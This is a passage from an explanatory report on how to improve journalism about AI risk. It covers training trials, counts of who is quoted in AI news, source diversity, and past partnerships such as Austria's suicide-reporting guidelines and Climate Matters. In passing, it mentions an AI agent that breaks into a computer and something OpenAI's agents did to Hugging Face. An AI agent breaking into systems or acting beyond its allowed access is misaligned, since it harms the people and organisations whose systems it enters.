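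The viewers also flagged more possible mistakes in existing articles. They may have become better at spotting errors or just more suspicious, and a suspicious reporter can dismiss sound warnings about AI along with bad ones. The most relevant result for newsrooms is also the least certain. Berger and colleagues checked 268 real articles in an exploratory follow-up, and the results suggest that trained journalists made fewer factual mistakes. This is encouraging, but the sample included only about one article for each person in the trial.

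A similar video could help with some AI stories. A reporter trained to check samples and statistics would mention the low response rate of AI Impacts' 2023 survey and not confuse its median with its mean. The five checks would be less useful for a story like Coxon's resignation, which involves no study. A reporter covering that story needs to know how to question a forecast, and nobody seems to have run an experiment on teaching journalists that skill.

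In *Can journalists be empowered through training and resources to counter misinformation?*, Bandiera and colleagues (2022) describe a trial in Bolivia that comes much closer to the ideal. The media development charity Internews received about 350 applications for a course on misinformation and judged 145 of the journalists eligible. The researchers randomly chose 73 to invite and kept the other 72 as a control group. The course was three two-hour Zoom workshops in 2020 on how false stories spread, how to check a photograph or a location, and how to write a fact-check.

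The researchers collected everything both groups published online, along with their social media posts. They surveyed the journalists about a year after the course and asked members of the public to judge some of each group's articles. The trial could therefore test whether the course changed what the journalists published and how readers judged it.

Attendance was good, with 63 of the 73 coming to at least one workshop. But Bandiera and colleagues registered the trial in July 2022, more than a year after it ended, and the registration gives no results. Trainees could get about $200 to produce a story, and the organisers sent them daily reports on the most widely shared news, so any improvement in their work might have come from the money or the reports rather than the teaching.

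### What trainees went on to publish

Some evaluators have compared trainees' published stories before and after a course, without an untrained group for comparison. Their findings are modest and sometimes unwelcome. *Science Training for Political Reporters* followed American political reporters who had attended a two-and-a-half-day science boot camp. Most of those who answered a survey just afterwards said they would try to put more science in their stories. Over the next six months, they included somewhat more scientific material and quoted scientists a little more. But across 439 articles, only the rise in the use of peer-reviewed studies was too large to put down to chance. Even that rise was small, with the relationship between training and the use of studies measuring 0.13 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

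The same reporters also wrote with more certainty and less tentativeness after the boot camp. That might be an improvement if they had learned to state well-established findings plainly, but extra confidence could make coverage worse on a subject as disputed as extinction risk. The researchers measured these changes with software that analyses wording, so the result doesn't show whether the confidence was justified.

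By contrast, *Science training and environmental journalism today* (Smith, Menezes and Gilbert, 2018) found that environmental reporters referred to scientific uncertainty slightly more often in the year after attending workshops run by the Metcalf Institute in the United States. They also chose somewhat different sources and put events in a wider context a little more often. These findings come from the stories of 20 journalists who had taken a week-long course, according to *Scientist-Journalist Interactions Are Key During Science Journalism Training*, a summary by NAAEE, an environmental education association. In interviews, another group of 20 participants valued meeting scientists most. A website such as the Cambridge toolkit can list experts but can't provide that contact.

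Training can also make journalists dependent on whoever provides it. *The Impact of Midcareer Training on Journalistic Work* (Becker, Vlad and colleagues) examined courses for health reporters at the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC). Afterwards the reporters wrote more about health risks and relied more on the CDC's experts. They didn't use more statistics or research findings, although the training covered statistics. Marcia Apperson's master's thesis, *Midcareer Training in Journalism* (2004), compared the trainees' articles and likewise found mixed results and less change than expected.

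The CDC result matters for AI courses because their trainees might come away with new contacts but the same habits. The experts in the Cambridge toolkit include people with "critical, pro-justice approaches to AI", while a Tarbell fellow who spends a week in the Bay Area will probably meet people who work at or near the AI companies. Either set of contacts would be useful, but an evaluator who only counted the experts quoted would miss a shift towards one camp.

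The largest reported change in published stories comes from political journalism. The University of Kansas' *Study finds engagement journalism training reduced 'horse race' political coverage* describes research on Democracy SOS, a programme that taught American newsrooms to write less about who is winning an election and more about the issues. The researchers analysed 1,388 stories from 19 participating outlets. The share of "horse race" stories fell from 27 per cent in 2018 to 13 per cent in 2022, while the share that drew on the concerns of local people rose from 6 to 27 per cent.

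The comparison doesn't prove that the training caused the changes, though the university credited it in its headline. Many newsrooms were trying to move away from horse-race stories at the time, and outlets that sign up for such a programme probably want to change already. Trusting News, an American project that studies how people decide which news to trust, warned that the researchers couldn't yet say definitively that the training had caused the changes, and that they were still coding control stories to find out.

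Some reformers have tried to influence journalists without training them. *Why do journalists fact-check?* (Graves, Nyhan and Reifler, 2016) describes a field experiment during the 2014 American elections. Newspapers published more fact-checking after receiving messages about its high professional status and its place among journalism's values, while messages about reader demand worked less well. The result suggests that some reporters already know how to check a claim but need a reason to do it. Someone who wants reporters to ask what an AI forecast is based on might do well to present the question as good journalism rather than as a public service.

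Graves and colleagues also found that good practice doesn't spread by itself. In 2012, newspapers in states where the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had a local partner did no more fact-checking than they otherwise would have. This is a reason to doubt that one trained reporter will influence a whole newsroom, as organisers of training often hope. Publishing scores doesn't always improve reporting either. *An Analysis of News Media Coverage of Complementary and Alternative Medicine* describes Media Doctor, an Australian website that rated health stories and published each outlet's scores over time. The researchers found no convincing improvement in stories about these treatments, though four of the 222 articles earned full marks, so good reporting was possible under ordinary conditions.

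### Back in the newsroom

A trained reporter still has to persuade an editor and meet a deadline. In 2026 the Leibniz Institute for Media Research (Hans-Bredow-Institut) held a Research Clinic where German reporters and editors who specialise in AI and technology discussed what prevents better coverage. *Hype vs. Doom*, by Braun and Eckert, describes four obstacles that training alone can't remove.

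Newsrooms mainly cover AI when something new, surprising or bad happens, which leaves little room for long-term analysis. A course can teach a reporter to question a product announcement, but an editor still has to let that reporter return to the product six months later. Marisa Porto, the journalism professor, told Straight Arrow that the system "rewards what's new" and that running a story even a day late can hurt it.

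Many newsrooms also leave AI to the technology desk, although it now affects hospitals, schools and courts. Coverage then depends on what a few specialists know, and outside experts contribute little. The Pulitzer Center's introductory and editors' courses address this obstacle. The journalists in Germany proposed teams of reporters, data scientists, software developers and specialists in other subjects when the organisers asked them to imagine unlimited resources.

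Participants blamed online platforms' algorithms for hype about AI even more than they blamed traditional news values. Training reporters cannot change how platforms rank their stories. Participants also said that journalists do most of their learning about AI in their free time. Even free courses take up that time, and the reporters who have the least of it may need the courses most.

The Research Clinic was a conversation among specialists, and Braun and Eckert don't report how many people held each view. *From Hype to Reality* gives numbers, though from a small, self-selected group. Between June and September 2024, Fermiano and Goerg asked 90 journalists in 32 countries what stood in the way of in-depth AI reporting. The journalists could choose more than one answer.

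| Obstacle to in-depth reporting on AI | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| Too little training in holding those who build and use AI to account | 53% |
| Not understanding basic AI concepts | 51% |
| The subject seems too complex | 40% |
| Newsroom doesn't support or understand the work | 39% |
| Hard to get data or sources | 34% |
| Too much AI hype | 18% |

When Fermiano and Goerg asked journalists what help they needed, 60 per cent chose training in basic concepts, the most popular option, and 56 per cent chose money for in-depth reporting. Only 18 per cent wanted reading material to teach themselves, which suggests limited demand for toolkits. Half of the journalists had never written a story about AI. The survey probably overstates demand for training, because the journalists had answered an invitation from the Pulitzer Center, which offers that kind of training.

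The specialists whom Fermiano and Goerg interviewed thought that good AI stories show both the potential and the limits of a system, follow what happens after someone starts using it, and include workers and consumers as well as companies. One of them argued that journalists already cover wars and economies this way and asked why they didn't do it for technology. Another described reporters who had learned to be sceptical but had no time to find out why, and who would phone to ask for a quick explanation of why some AI system was bad. A short course could easily produce more reporters like that, because teaching people to distrust companies takes less time than teaching them to investigate.

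Employers created part of the problem. *Science Training for Journalists* explains that American newsrooms lost many specialist reporters from the mid-2000s and cut their own training to save money, which made outside courses essential. An earlier paper, *Midcareer Training of Journalists* (Becker, Vlad and colleagues, 2004), cites an estimate that American news companies spent about 1 per cent of their payroll on training, half the rate for companies in general. It also cites a study of trainees in southern Africa, some of whom were frustrated that their workplaces wouldn't let them use what they had learned.

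For these reasons, *Quality of information in news media reports*, a systematic review of health news, recommends that outlets train their journalists and also give them adequate conditions for research and writing. Of the three AI programmes, only the Tarbell Fellowship does much to improve those conditions, since it pays for nine months of a journalist's time in a newsroom. Most reporters who cover AI will never have a fellowship, and the most useful change for them may be having an editor who lets them follow up earlier stories.

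## Does quoting a wider range of people change the coverage?

Critics of AI coverage complain that reporters too often rely on people at AI companies, and many of these critics ask for a wider range of sources. Articles that quote people outside the companies are more critical of AI, but that may be because reporters already writing critical stories seek out such sources. A more critical story also isn't necessarily more accurate.

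### Who gets quoted

The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, examined eight months of coverage in six British news outlets. Industry supplied 33 per cent of the different sources, almost twice the share from universities. The accompanying press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, gave the figure as a third of articles, which is a different measure because one executive can appear in dozens of articles. Researchers in Canada, whose work Nielsen summarised, found that established news outlets there treated AI more as business news than as science and included "very few critical voices".

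Some of the academics in such counts also work for companies. For the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts* (2019), Brennen, Anne Schulz and colleagues searched 114 news outlets for the names of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16 per cent with industry ties received 65 per cent of the news mentions but only 18 per cent of the scholarly citations. Company publicity departments may explain part of the gap, but companies also hire academics who are already famous.

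Newer counts differ on how far industry dominates. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, analysed *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67 per cent of the people quoted worked for technology companies. Civil society groups supplied only 3.5 per cent of the people mentioned. Lüders, Promies and colleagues, in *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT*, examined 905 articles about text-generating AI that ten newspapers and magazines published between November 2022 and April 2024. They found that companies and science each had a 30 per cent share in Germany.

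The two counts measure different things. Barakat counted everyone quoted, including people whose company was the subject of the story, whereas Lüders and colleagues counted only people who commented on the technology. The *Times* also covers the country where most of the big AI companies are based. Barakat doesn't say how many articles she analysed, so it is hard to tell how reliable her percentages are.

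Lüders and colleagues also sorted the speakers in the German coverage by type of expertise. Of the 730 they classed as experts, about 41 per cent had practical skill in developing AI, 25 per cent offered ethical judgement and 20 per cent studied how the technology works. They concluded that readers lacked independent assessments of what the technology can do. But their method infers people's skills from where they work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, counts as an expert in developing AI because Google develops it, so some of the 41 per cent may be managers rather than engineers. The "ethical" group is also loosely defined, and includes the novelist John Grisham.

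Kassova's *Four biases that leave under-represented groups out of GenAI-assisted journalism* reports that men featured four times as often as women in her consultancy's analysis of five million online articles from 2023 that mentioned AI. English-language media quoted five men (Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Geoffrey Hinton, Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman) eight times as often as all 42 women on *Time* magazine's list of influential people in AI. Four of the five helped to found large technology companies, so the gap partly reflects who runs the industry.

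The imbalance extends beyond AI. According to GMMP (2025), the latest report of the Global Media Monitoring Project, women's share of voices in the news worldwide stopped rising in 2010. The Persistent's *When An Expert Is Needed, Media Still Quotes Mostly Men* reports that the project found women made up about 40 per cent of people in the news in North America and fewer than one in five in Asia and the Middle East.

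There seems to be no comparable count of where the people quoted in AI news come from. The media-monitoring firm Carma instead counted companies and products in 12,000 articles from 37 markets in 2025. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT featured in 36 per cent of coverage and the Chinese model DeepSeek in 19 per cent. Those figures show whose products get attention but not who is quoted, since a story about ChatGPT could quote people from any country.

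### Three kinds of diversity

An editor who promises more diverse voices could mean any of three things. Demographic diversity is variety in sources' characteristics, such as sex, ethnicity or country. Disciplinary diversity is variety in their expertise. A story about an AI agent that breaks into a computer might need a security engineer, and one about software that sets drivers' pay might need a labour lawyer. Diversity of opinion is variety in their views on AI risk.

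A group of sources can easily be diverse in gender, profession, region or opinion without being diverse in the others. Quoting Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender improves the gender balance, but both say the industry exaggerates what its machines can do. Ajeya Cotra and Heidy Khlaaf are also both women, but Cotra takes the talk of catastrophe far more seriously than Khlaaf. An economist, a lawyer and a sociologist from three continents could all share Khlaaf's view, or Cotra's.

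The three kinds of diversity also correct different faults in coverage. People affected by a system can report harm that its makers haven't noticed or mentioned, and specialists can catch mistakes outside the AI researchers' own field. Audiences learn that experts disagree only when coverage includes a diversity of opinion, and an editor must still decide how much room each opinion deserves.

People disagree even about how to sort opinions on AI. In late 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's sceptics into those who think it is "real and dangerous" and those who think it is "fake and it sucks". Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, replied that Newton was wrong about who the sceptics are and what they believe. A newsroom that used Newton's scheme to check the balance of its sources would struggle to place a lawyer who has no opinion on how impressive AI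 is but has one on who should be held responsible when it wrongly cuts off someone's benefits.

### Insiders and the "sceptics box"

Bender's "sceptics box" complaint is about how reporters treat critics of the industry when they quote them at all. Prospect reported that she wants "many different kinds of expertise" to counter the companies' power.

She said in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) that people who warn that AI will kill everyone and people who promise that it will solve every problem both say all-powerful machines are inevitable and close. The media then present the choice as whether those machines will be good or bad. A broadcaster who books one speaker of each kind may think the debate is balanced, although nobody in the studio questions whether such machines are coming soon.

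Barakat found examples of the same treatment in the *Times*. When its reporters cited "experts" on what a technology could do, they typically meant people from the industry, but they called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". One article named its industry sources but gave a single sentence to the warnings of unnamed "civil society groups and academics". Reporters mostly presented outsiders as doubters, whatever they had said. Barakat doesn't count how often this happened, so her examples illustrate Bender's complaint but don't show how common the problem is.

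The label "sceptic" does suit some critics, and some of them are wrong about the technology. In *AI Is Too Consequential For Half-Baked Lefty Critiques*, the journalist Jesse Singal complains of "denialism" among left-wing critics of AI. He relies partly on his own use of chatbots, which he finds shockingly good at editing his drafts. Reporters should check critics' claims about what AI can't do as carefully as companies' claims about what it can.

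Defenders of the current practice reply that insiders know things nobody else does. If reporters had quoted only independent academics after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, the public would have heard less about what company researchers feared.

Lüders and colleagues code expertise, which a reporter can ask for, separately from inside information such as company secrets, which nobody knows to ask about until the insider speaks. Someone who offers only inside information doesn't count as an expert in their study. By this reasoning, Coxon was a witness to what his colleagues believed and how quickly their models were improving, but not an authority on whether humanity will survive. A reporter can ask the insider what happened and then ask someone with no stake in the company what it means.

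Not all insiders promote their industry. Vicsek and colleagues found that 32 of their 208 American newspaper articles cited a former company employee, and that costs outweighed benefits in 56 per cent of those 32. One of these employees was Gebru, who helped to lead Google's work on ethical AI before the company fired her.

### Directories, trackers and grants

Expert directories, which are searchable lists of people reporters can contact, help reporters who don't know whom to call. The London Science Media Centre keeps a private one, and the Cambridge toolkit for journalists includes another. But Reuters Institute research suggests that finding names isn't the main difficulty. More than half of the highly cited academics in the study never appeared in the news, although anyone could have found their names on Google Scholar. Journalists told the researchers that they return to people who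 have already given quick, usable quotes, and some admitted taking quotes from other outlets' stories. Being listed in a directory doesn't guarantee that someone a reporter has never interviewed will speak clearly an hour before the deadline.

Some newsrooms track their sources to widen the range of people they quote. Teams in the BBC's 50:50 project count the men and women who contribute to their programmes and aim for equal numbers. *DIANES* (2022) describes several tracking tools. Reporters at the American broadcaster NPR use one called Dex to record details of their sources and call up reports on them later. Another, the Gender Gap Tracker, is software that counts the men and women quoted in news text.

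A Spanish team is building a tracker specifically for AI news. *Analyzing Women's Representation and Gender Bias in AI Media Coverage* (Garcelán, Peláez-Moreno and Onorati, 2025) describes software that finds names in articles from four national newspapers and infers each person's gender. The tracker has produced no final results, and its models do not yet analyse quotations and sources reliably. These trackers also encourage newsrooms to improve whatever is easiest to count, and software can guess a person's gender from a first name but not their views on AI risk.

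The evidence that tracking sources changes who gets quoted is weak. ANU Reporter's *New research shows men still outnumber women as experts in science news* reports that women made up 45 per cent of the people quoted in Australian science news in 2018–22, compared with 20 per cent in earlier studies. But more women were also writing about science, and male journalists were more likely to quote men, so hiring may have contributed more to the change than tracking did. Newsrooms also choose whether to track their sources, so a rise in their figures wouldn't show how much of it was due to tracking.

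Campaigners can also change who gets quoted by making news themselves. Lüders and colleagues found that the mix of speakers in the German press shifted after an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In April, people with development skills, who usually work for AI companies, were the largest group at 35 per cent of those quoted, and people offering ethical judgement made up 18 per cent. Both groups were quoted more than ordinary users, who had dominated until then. The researchers suggest that the letter caused the shift, which didn't last.

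The Pulitzer Center tries to build longer relationships through its *South to South AI Accountability CoLab*, which connects reporting on AI with civil society groups and academics in Africa, Latin America, and South and Southeast Asia. More than 100 people attended its three "learning circles". It also chose 13 projects from 160 applications for small grants (Pulitzer Center, 2025), including workshops for data workers in Kenya, an illustrated booklet by young Nigerians, and an online library of documents about data centres in the Mexican state of Querétaro.

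Most of this work brings journalism to new audiences but does little to bring new people into journalism. Every applicant had to build its project around at least one story from the Center's network. The Querétaro library could give reporters new material, and the Kenyan workshops might introduce them to new sources, but the Pulitzer Center describes what the projects plan to do, not whether they changed who is quoted. The stories also all deal with surveillance, labour and other present harms. The programme is therefore strong on demographic and disciplinary diversity, but it isn't designed to include people who think extinction is the bigger problem.

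### Do new sources change the story?

The best evidence comes from Vicsek and colleagues, who recorded whether each article's sources had a stake in the AI product under discussion. University researchers counted as having a stake if they were developing the product.

| Sources cited in the article | Number of articles | Benefits outweigh costs | Costs outweigh benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake | 52 | 71% | 21% |
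| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only people without a stake, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The differences are large, and Vicsek and colleagues recommend that journalists quote more people from civil society and government, along with scholars critical of AI. But the type of story may determine both the sources and the tone. A reporter covering a product launch calls the company, while a reporter investigating a biased algorithm calls the people it has harmed. Adding another quotation probably wouldn't have changed the tone of either story. The sample is also weighted towards the *Wall Street Journal* and predates ChatGPT.

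Activists appeared in only eight articles, seven of which stressed costs. Eight articles are too few to show what would happen if reporters quoted activists routinely. Reporters may also have quoted these activists because the story was already about harm.

Journalists can also raise doubts themselves. Among articles that cited only people with a stake, costs still outweighed benefits in 38 per cent of those in the *New York Times*, compared with 7 per cent in the *Wall Street Journal*. Vicsek and colleagues read these articles closely and found that the reporters had voiced their own criticism. An informed reporter may improve a story as much as an extra source would, although readers then have to trust the reporter's judgement.

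Quoting new sources may change a story's tone without making it more accurate. An extra critic might correct a false claim about what AI can do, but might also wrongly say that it can't do something. To find out, researchers would have to compare the factual claims in stories that cover the same event but quote different people, and none of these studies did that.

In some cases, outside experts have strengthened a story's claims. The Pulitzer Center's *Grant Will Fund Teams Working Together To Examine AI's Impact on Communities* (2026) cites an investigation of how the ride-hailing company Grab raises its prices in the Philippines, for which several statisticians analysed the data. It also describes a lawyer who worked unpaid with a reporter to reconstruct a case for an investigation of the dating-app company Match Group. The Center chose these examples itself, and it doesn't say what the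 stories would have claimed without the experts' help. But the statisticians and the lawyer worked on the evidence during the reporting, so they had much more chance to affect the stories' claims than someone asked to comment on a finished draft.

The Center now offers teams up to $20,000 to work in this way. Each team must include a journalist and either an academic or a member of a civil society group. The projects are due to run in South and Southeast Asia from October 2026 to March 2027.

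## Have joint efforts by experts, charities and journalists worked on other subjects?

The Pulitzer Center is paying teams of journalists and outside experts to investigate AI, but their work is due to run until March 2027, so it is too early to judge the results. Partnerships on other subjects have run long enough for researchers to study them. The evidence of success is strongest for suicide reporting in Austria and for a programme that gives American television weathercasters local material about climate change. Experts agreed about the facts in both cases, but they disagree about AI risk. Two other projects, one that graded health stories and one that checked election rumours, did careful work, but there is little evidence that they changed journalism or public understanding.

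### Suicide reporting in Austria

News reports that describe a suicide prominently or in detail can lead vulnerable people to imitate it. In the mid-1980s, suicides on the Vienna underground rose while newspapers covered them sensationally. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines for journalists and discussed them with the newspapers. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck, in *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting*, reported that coverage changed markedly, and that suicides and attempts on the underground fell by more than 80 per cent between the first and second halves of 1987 and stayed low. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, a review, reports that the number fell from 19 to 3 but cautions that the guidelines have not been proven to be the cause.

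That caution is reasonable, because campaigners tend to act when numbers are unusually high, and such numbers often fall on their own. The early researchers also judged the improvement in coverage from their own impressions and did not code articles systematically.

Sonneck and another colleague later examined the coverage more closely and analysed suicides across Austria. They projected the trend before 1987 forward and compared it with what happened afterwards. They estimated that the country had about 81 fewer suicides a year than it would have had otherwise, with a plausible range of 13 to 149. The fall was largest where the cooperating newspapers reached the most people. This regional pattern is the best evidence in the case, because any rival explanation, such as better psychiatric care, would also have to account for it.

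Results from other countries are less clear. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries that compared the periods before and after guidelines were introduced. Reporting clearly improved on three of the 13 recommendations examined. Journalists became a third more likely to leave out the method, 56 per cent more likely to include accurate facts about suicide and its prevention, and 16 per cent more likely to avoid blaming a death on a single cause. Sensational headlines became slightly less common, but that could be chance.

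Only three of the studies measured deaths, one in Austria and two in Canada. Together they suggest a fall of 3 per cent, but the data are compatible with anything from a 16 per cent fall to an 11 per cent rise. Scotti Requena and colleagues, some of whom wrote the original studies, think cooperation explains much of the variation, but they couldn't test this because too few of the studies described how the organisers promoted their guidelines. In Australia, where journalists helped to write the guidelines and a support team visited newsrooms, reporting improved on points where it hadn't elsewhere. In Canada, some journalists opposed the guidelines.

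For *News for life*, Arendt, Markiewitz and Scherr invited 63 German newsrooms in 2019 to take a short online course built around a video of an expert explaining the guidelines on reporting suicide. Twenty-two accepted. The researchers coded 4,015 articles and found that the number revealing the method or place of a suicide dropped by about half after each of two rounds of training, compared with the earlier trend. But newsrooms that had turned the course down improved just as much. The invitation may have reminded them of the guidelines, or something unrelated may have changed the whole German press. If the researchers had looked only at the newsrooms that took the course, they would probably have credited it with the entire drop.

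Arendt and colleagues did find one difference. Trained newsrooms accounted for 4 of the 13 surges in harmful stories before the first round of training and 4 of the 19 afterwards. The researchers treat this as significant, but with so few surges, chance could easily produce a change of that size. They also estimate that there were 17 fewer suicides over a year in the five states where the trained local newspapers were based than in the rest of Germany, though they call the evidence tentative. Improvements may not last. In an American study they cite, journalists followed new guidelines for a while and then went back to sensational headlines and speculation about causes.

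### Climate Matters

Local weather forecasts reach many people who would never look for information about climate science. Around 2010, though, few American weathercasters talked about climate change on air. Many told researchers that they lacked time, trusted information and suitable graphics. Only 31 per cent were convinced that people were the main cause of global warming.

George Mason University and the non-profit Climate Central tried to remove the practical obstacles. They started with one presenter, Jim Gandy of WLTX in Columbia, South Carolina. According to Community-Based Social Marketing's *Climate Matters Program for TV Weathercasters*, they chose him because he was influential among his colleagues, his managers supported the idea, and his viewers lived in a conservative area where people would be hard to persuade on the subject. Over a year he broadcast 13 segments of about two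 minutes each, using local data and graphics prepared by the team.

Zhao, Maibach and colleagues (2014) measured the effect in *Climate Change Education Through TV Weathercasts*. They telephoned 1,068 local news viewers, about half of whom watched WLTX, before the series began. A year later they questioned 502 of them again, along with 910 new viewers. WLTX viewers were more likely than viewers of competing stations to hold beliefs that matched the science, even after the researchers allowed for earlier views and politics.

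However, people choose which channel to watch, and those who stayed with Gandy may have been more open to the subject, which might explain the result. More than half of the original group also dropped out before the second survey, but the new sample showed a similar pattern, so the dropouts probably don't explain it.

A randomised experiment removed that problem. Feygina, Myers and colleagues (2020), in *Localized Climate Reporting by TV Weathercasters Enhances Public Understanding of Climate Change*, recruited 1,200 people in Chicago and Miami to watch three short videos online. Half saw a well-known local weathercaster explain how climate change was affecting their area, and half saw the same person give ordinary forecasts. The climate group scored slightly higher on most questions, which used scales from 1 to 11:

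| Question | Forecasts | Climate reports | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is climate change happening? | 8.91 | 9.24 | 0.33 |
| Do people cause it? | 8.05 | 8.28 | 0.23 (could be chance) |
| How concerned are you? | 8.12 | 8.57 | 0.45 |
| How well do you feel you understand it? | 7.80 | 8.38 | 0.58 |

Liberals and conservatives responded about equally. The gains were small, but participants had watched less than six minutes of video. The researchers questioned them immediately afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasted. The largest gain in the table was in how well people felt they understood climate change, which may differ from how well they actually understood it.

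From 2013 the organisers of Climate Matters offered their material to every weathercaster in the country. By autumn 2019, 797 were taking part, and the number of climate stories they aired had risen from 69 in 2014 to 3,535, according to *Impact of the Climate Matters Program on Public Understanding of Climate Change* (Myers, Maibach and colleagues, 2020). The paper also compared these broadcasts with 20 national surveys of 23,635 people. Where weathercasters used the material more, people were more certain that climate change was happening, but the difference was tiny. An area with distinctly heavier use than average scored about 0.05 higher on a nine-point scale. Only some versions of the analysis found a link between use of the material and the belief that people cause climate change.

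Two further results make it doubtful that the broadcasts caused even this difference. People in areas where weathercasters used the material heavily were no more likely to remember a weathercaster talking about global warming, and the link was no stronger among people who followed the forecast closely. Myers and colleagues reply that people remember their own viewing badly and that most areas had seen very few of the stories. They also concede that weathercasters may have used the material more where viewers already accepted the science. Several of the researchers helped run Climate Matters, and they ask for an independent evaluation.

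There is stronger evidence that the programme changed what weathercasters did. Taking part was the best predictor of whether a weathercaster had reported on climate change in the previous year, though keen presenters were probably more likely to sign up. *TV Weathercasters and Climate Education* (Maibach, 2019) attributes much of the growth in coverage to the programme's material. It doesn't attribute the change in weathercasters' own beliefs to the programme, although by 2017 about 80 per cent of them accepted that people were causing climate change.

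### Grading health stories

Gary Schwitzer, who taught journalism at the University of Minnesota, tried to improve health reporting by grading it. A team from journalism, medicine and public health applied ten criteria to American news stories claiming that a treatment was safe or effective (Schwitzer, 2007, in *HealthNewsReview.org*). Reviewers asked, for example, whether the reporter had covered the costs, harms and quality of the evidence. The project told journalists their grades, according to EASE's *How Do US Journalists Cover Treatments, Tests, Products, and Procedures?* (2008).

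*How Do US Journalists Cover Treatments, Tests, Products, and Procedures?* (Schwitzer, 2008) found that between 62 and 77 per cent of the first 500 stories reviewed failed on each of five points, including costs, harms and the quality of the evidence. Schwitzer (2024) reports that the team reviewed more than 2,600 stories and 600 press releases over 16 years, at a peak cost of $800,000 a year. According to Nieman Lab, less than a third of all the stories covered costs adequately and less than 40 per cent dealt with harms or the quality of the evidence.

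These figures don't show whether grading improved health journalism, because Schwitzer had no comparison group of similar journalists whose work nobody graded. The available evidence looks discouraging. Columbia Journalism Review's *mixed grades for med coverage* reported that he stopped reviewing network television in 2009, after three and a half years and 228 segments, because the stories were "not getting much better". Some journalists and readers may still have learned from the reviews, but story grades can't show whether they did.

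Reviews also come too late for the people who read the original story, and the journalists hadn't agreed to take part. The criteria may be more useful to reformers than the grades. A reviewer could mark a story down for ignoring a drug's side effects without deciding whether the drug was worth taking.

### CrossCheck

In CrossCheck, rival French newsrooms checked rumours together before the 2017 presidential election. First Draft, a non-profit that helps journalists verify online material, organised the project. Google paid for it, and Facebook paid for advertising on its own platform. From 27 February to 5 May, more than 100 journalists in 33 newsrooms used a shared checklist to record who had created each rumour, when, and whether they had found the original version. They generally ignored rumours that few people had seen, to avoid spreading them. Once at least two newsrooms endorsed a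 finding, journalists at the news agency AFP reviewed it, and the project published it with the logos of the newsrooms that endorsed it. CrossCheck published 67 of these reports and never had to issue a correction.

In *The Impact of CrossCheck on Journalists & the Audience*, Smyrnaios, Chauvet and Marty (2017) interviewed 16 of the participants, who said that showing their work to competitors had made them more careful. The much weaker evidence about audiences comes from 29 questionnaire replies and seven interviews. Respondents said they trusted the reports more because several newsrooms had signed them, and some claimed to have changed other people's minds about how to vote. But all of them had already sent CrossCheck a question or commented on its Facebook page, so they were probably among its keenest readers.

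Smyrnaios and colleagues' evaluation of CrossCheck had no comparison group and didn't test what people knew before or after reading. First Draft commissioned the evaluation, and co-author Chauvet had worked on CrossCheck as an editor. The project's 180,000 Facebook followers aren't good evidence of public interest, because the total climbed steeply once Facebook's advertising began. Nieman Lab's *The French election is over* (2017) quoted a warning that it would show "a lot of hubris" to recommend the model to everyone before social scientists had studied it.

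The interviews are more useful for explaining why competitors cooperated. Journalists told the researchers that a debunked rumour isn't a scoop, so they lost little by sharing it. They had also watched false stories spread during the 2016 American election and feared the same in France. First Draft's organisers launched the project only six weeks after the first meeting, and they suspect that with more time senior editors would have refused. Similar attempts around the British and German elections were less successful at getting newsrooms to work together.

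### What the projects had in common

Four cases can't prove which features made a project succeed, but they suggest some conditions.

| Project | Shared goal | Agreed evidence | Usable on deadline | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian guidelines | Fewer imitative suicides | Mostly | Yes, simple rules | 18 years of follow-up |
| Climate Matters | Viewers who understand climate change | Yes | Yes, ready-made graphics | Since 2010 |
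| HealthNewsReview | Weak, since journalists hadn't signed up | Mostly | No, reviews followed publication | 16 years |
| CrossCheck | Stopping election rumours | Yes, for each published report | Partly, since checking was slow | 10 weeks |

The Austrian guidelines and Climate Matters met all four conditions and also have the best evidence of an effect. HealthNewsReview lasted almost as long as the Austrian follow-up period but gave reporters little help while they were writing. CrossCheck helped reporters while they were writing but ended with the election.

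The people who argue about AI risk don't share a goal the way Austrian editors and psychiatrists did. A project that made coverage less frightening would please Nirit Weiss-Blatt but dismay many safety researchers. Both sides might support a narrower goal, such as having news stories give the source, the date and the predicted event for any forecast they report.

The suicide guidelines would be a poor model for another reason. They ask journalists to leave out true details because publishing them can cause deaths. Nobody has shown that reporting a warning about AI makes the catastrophe it describes more likely, so a rule against reporting such warnings prominently would only keep information from the public.

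### When the experts disagree

The largest difference is that the experts writing material for a joint project on AI risk would disagree with one another about what is true, whereas the scientists who supplied material for Climate Matters agreed. Most weathercasters doubted that people were the main cause of global warming when Climate Matters began, so journalists can evidently join a project before they are convinced.

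This disagreement makes a persuasive programme risky. The viewers in Feygina and colleagues' experiment moved towards what a trusted presenter told them, and the experiment's design didn't require the message to be true. If the Center for AI Safety wrote the weekly segments, viewers would probably become more worried about extinction. If Timnit Gebru's institute wrote them, viewers might become less worried about extinction and more worried about discrimination or working conditions. An evaluator could measure either change but couldn't call it a gain in public understanding without first deciding who was right.

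A joint project could avoid this problem by sticking to claims that people can check. Researchers who disagree about the risk of extinction can still agree on what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, how a survey question was worded, or whether a company kept a promise. CrossCheck required two newsrooms to endorse each report, and a similar project on AI could require a safety researcher and a critic of the industry to endorse the same wording. CrossCheck also had a label for claims with insufficient evidence, which would suit many statements about AI's future.

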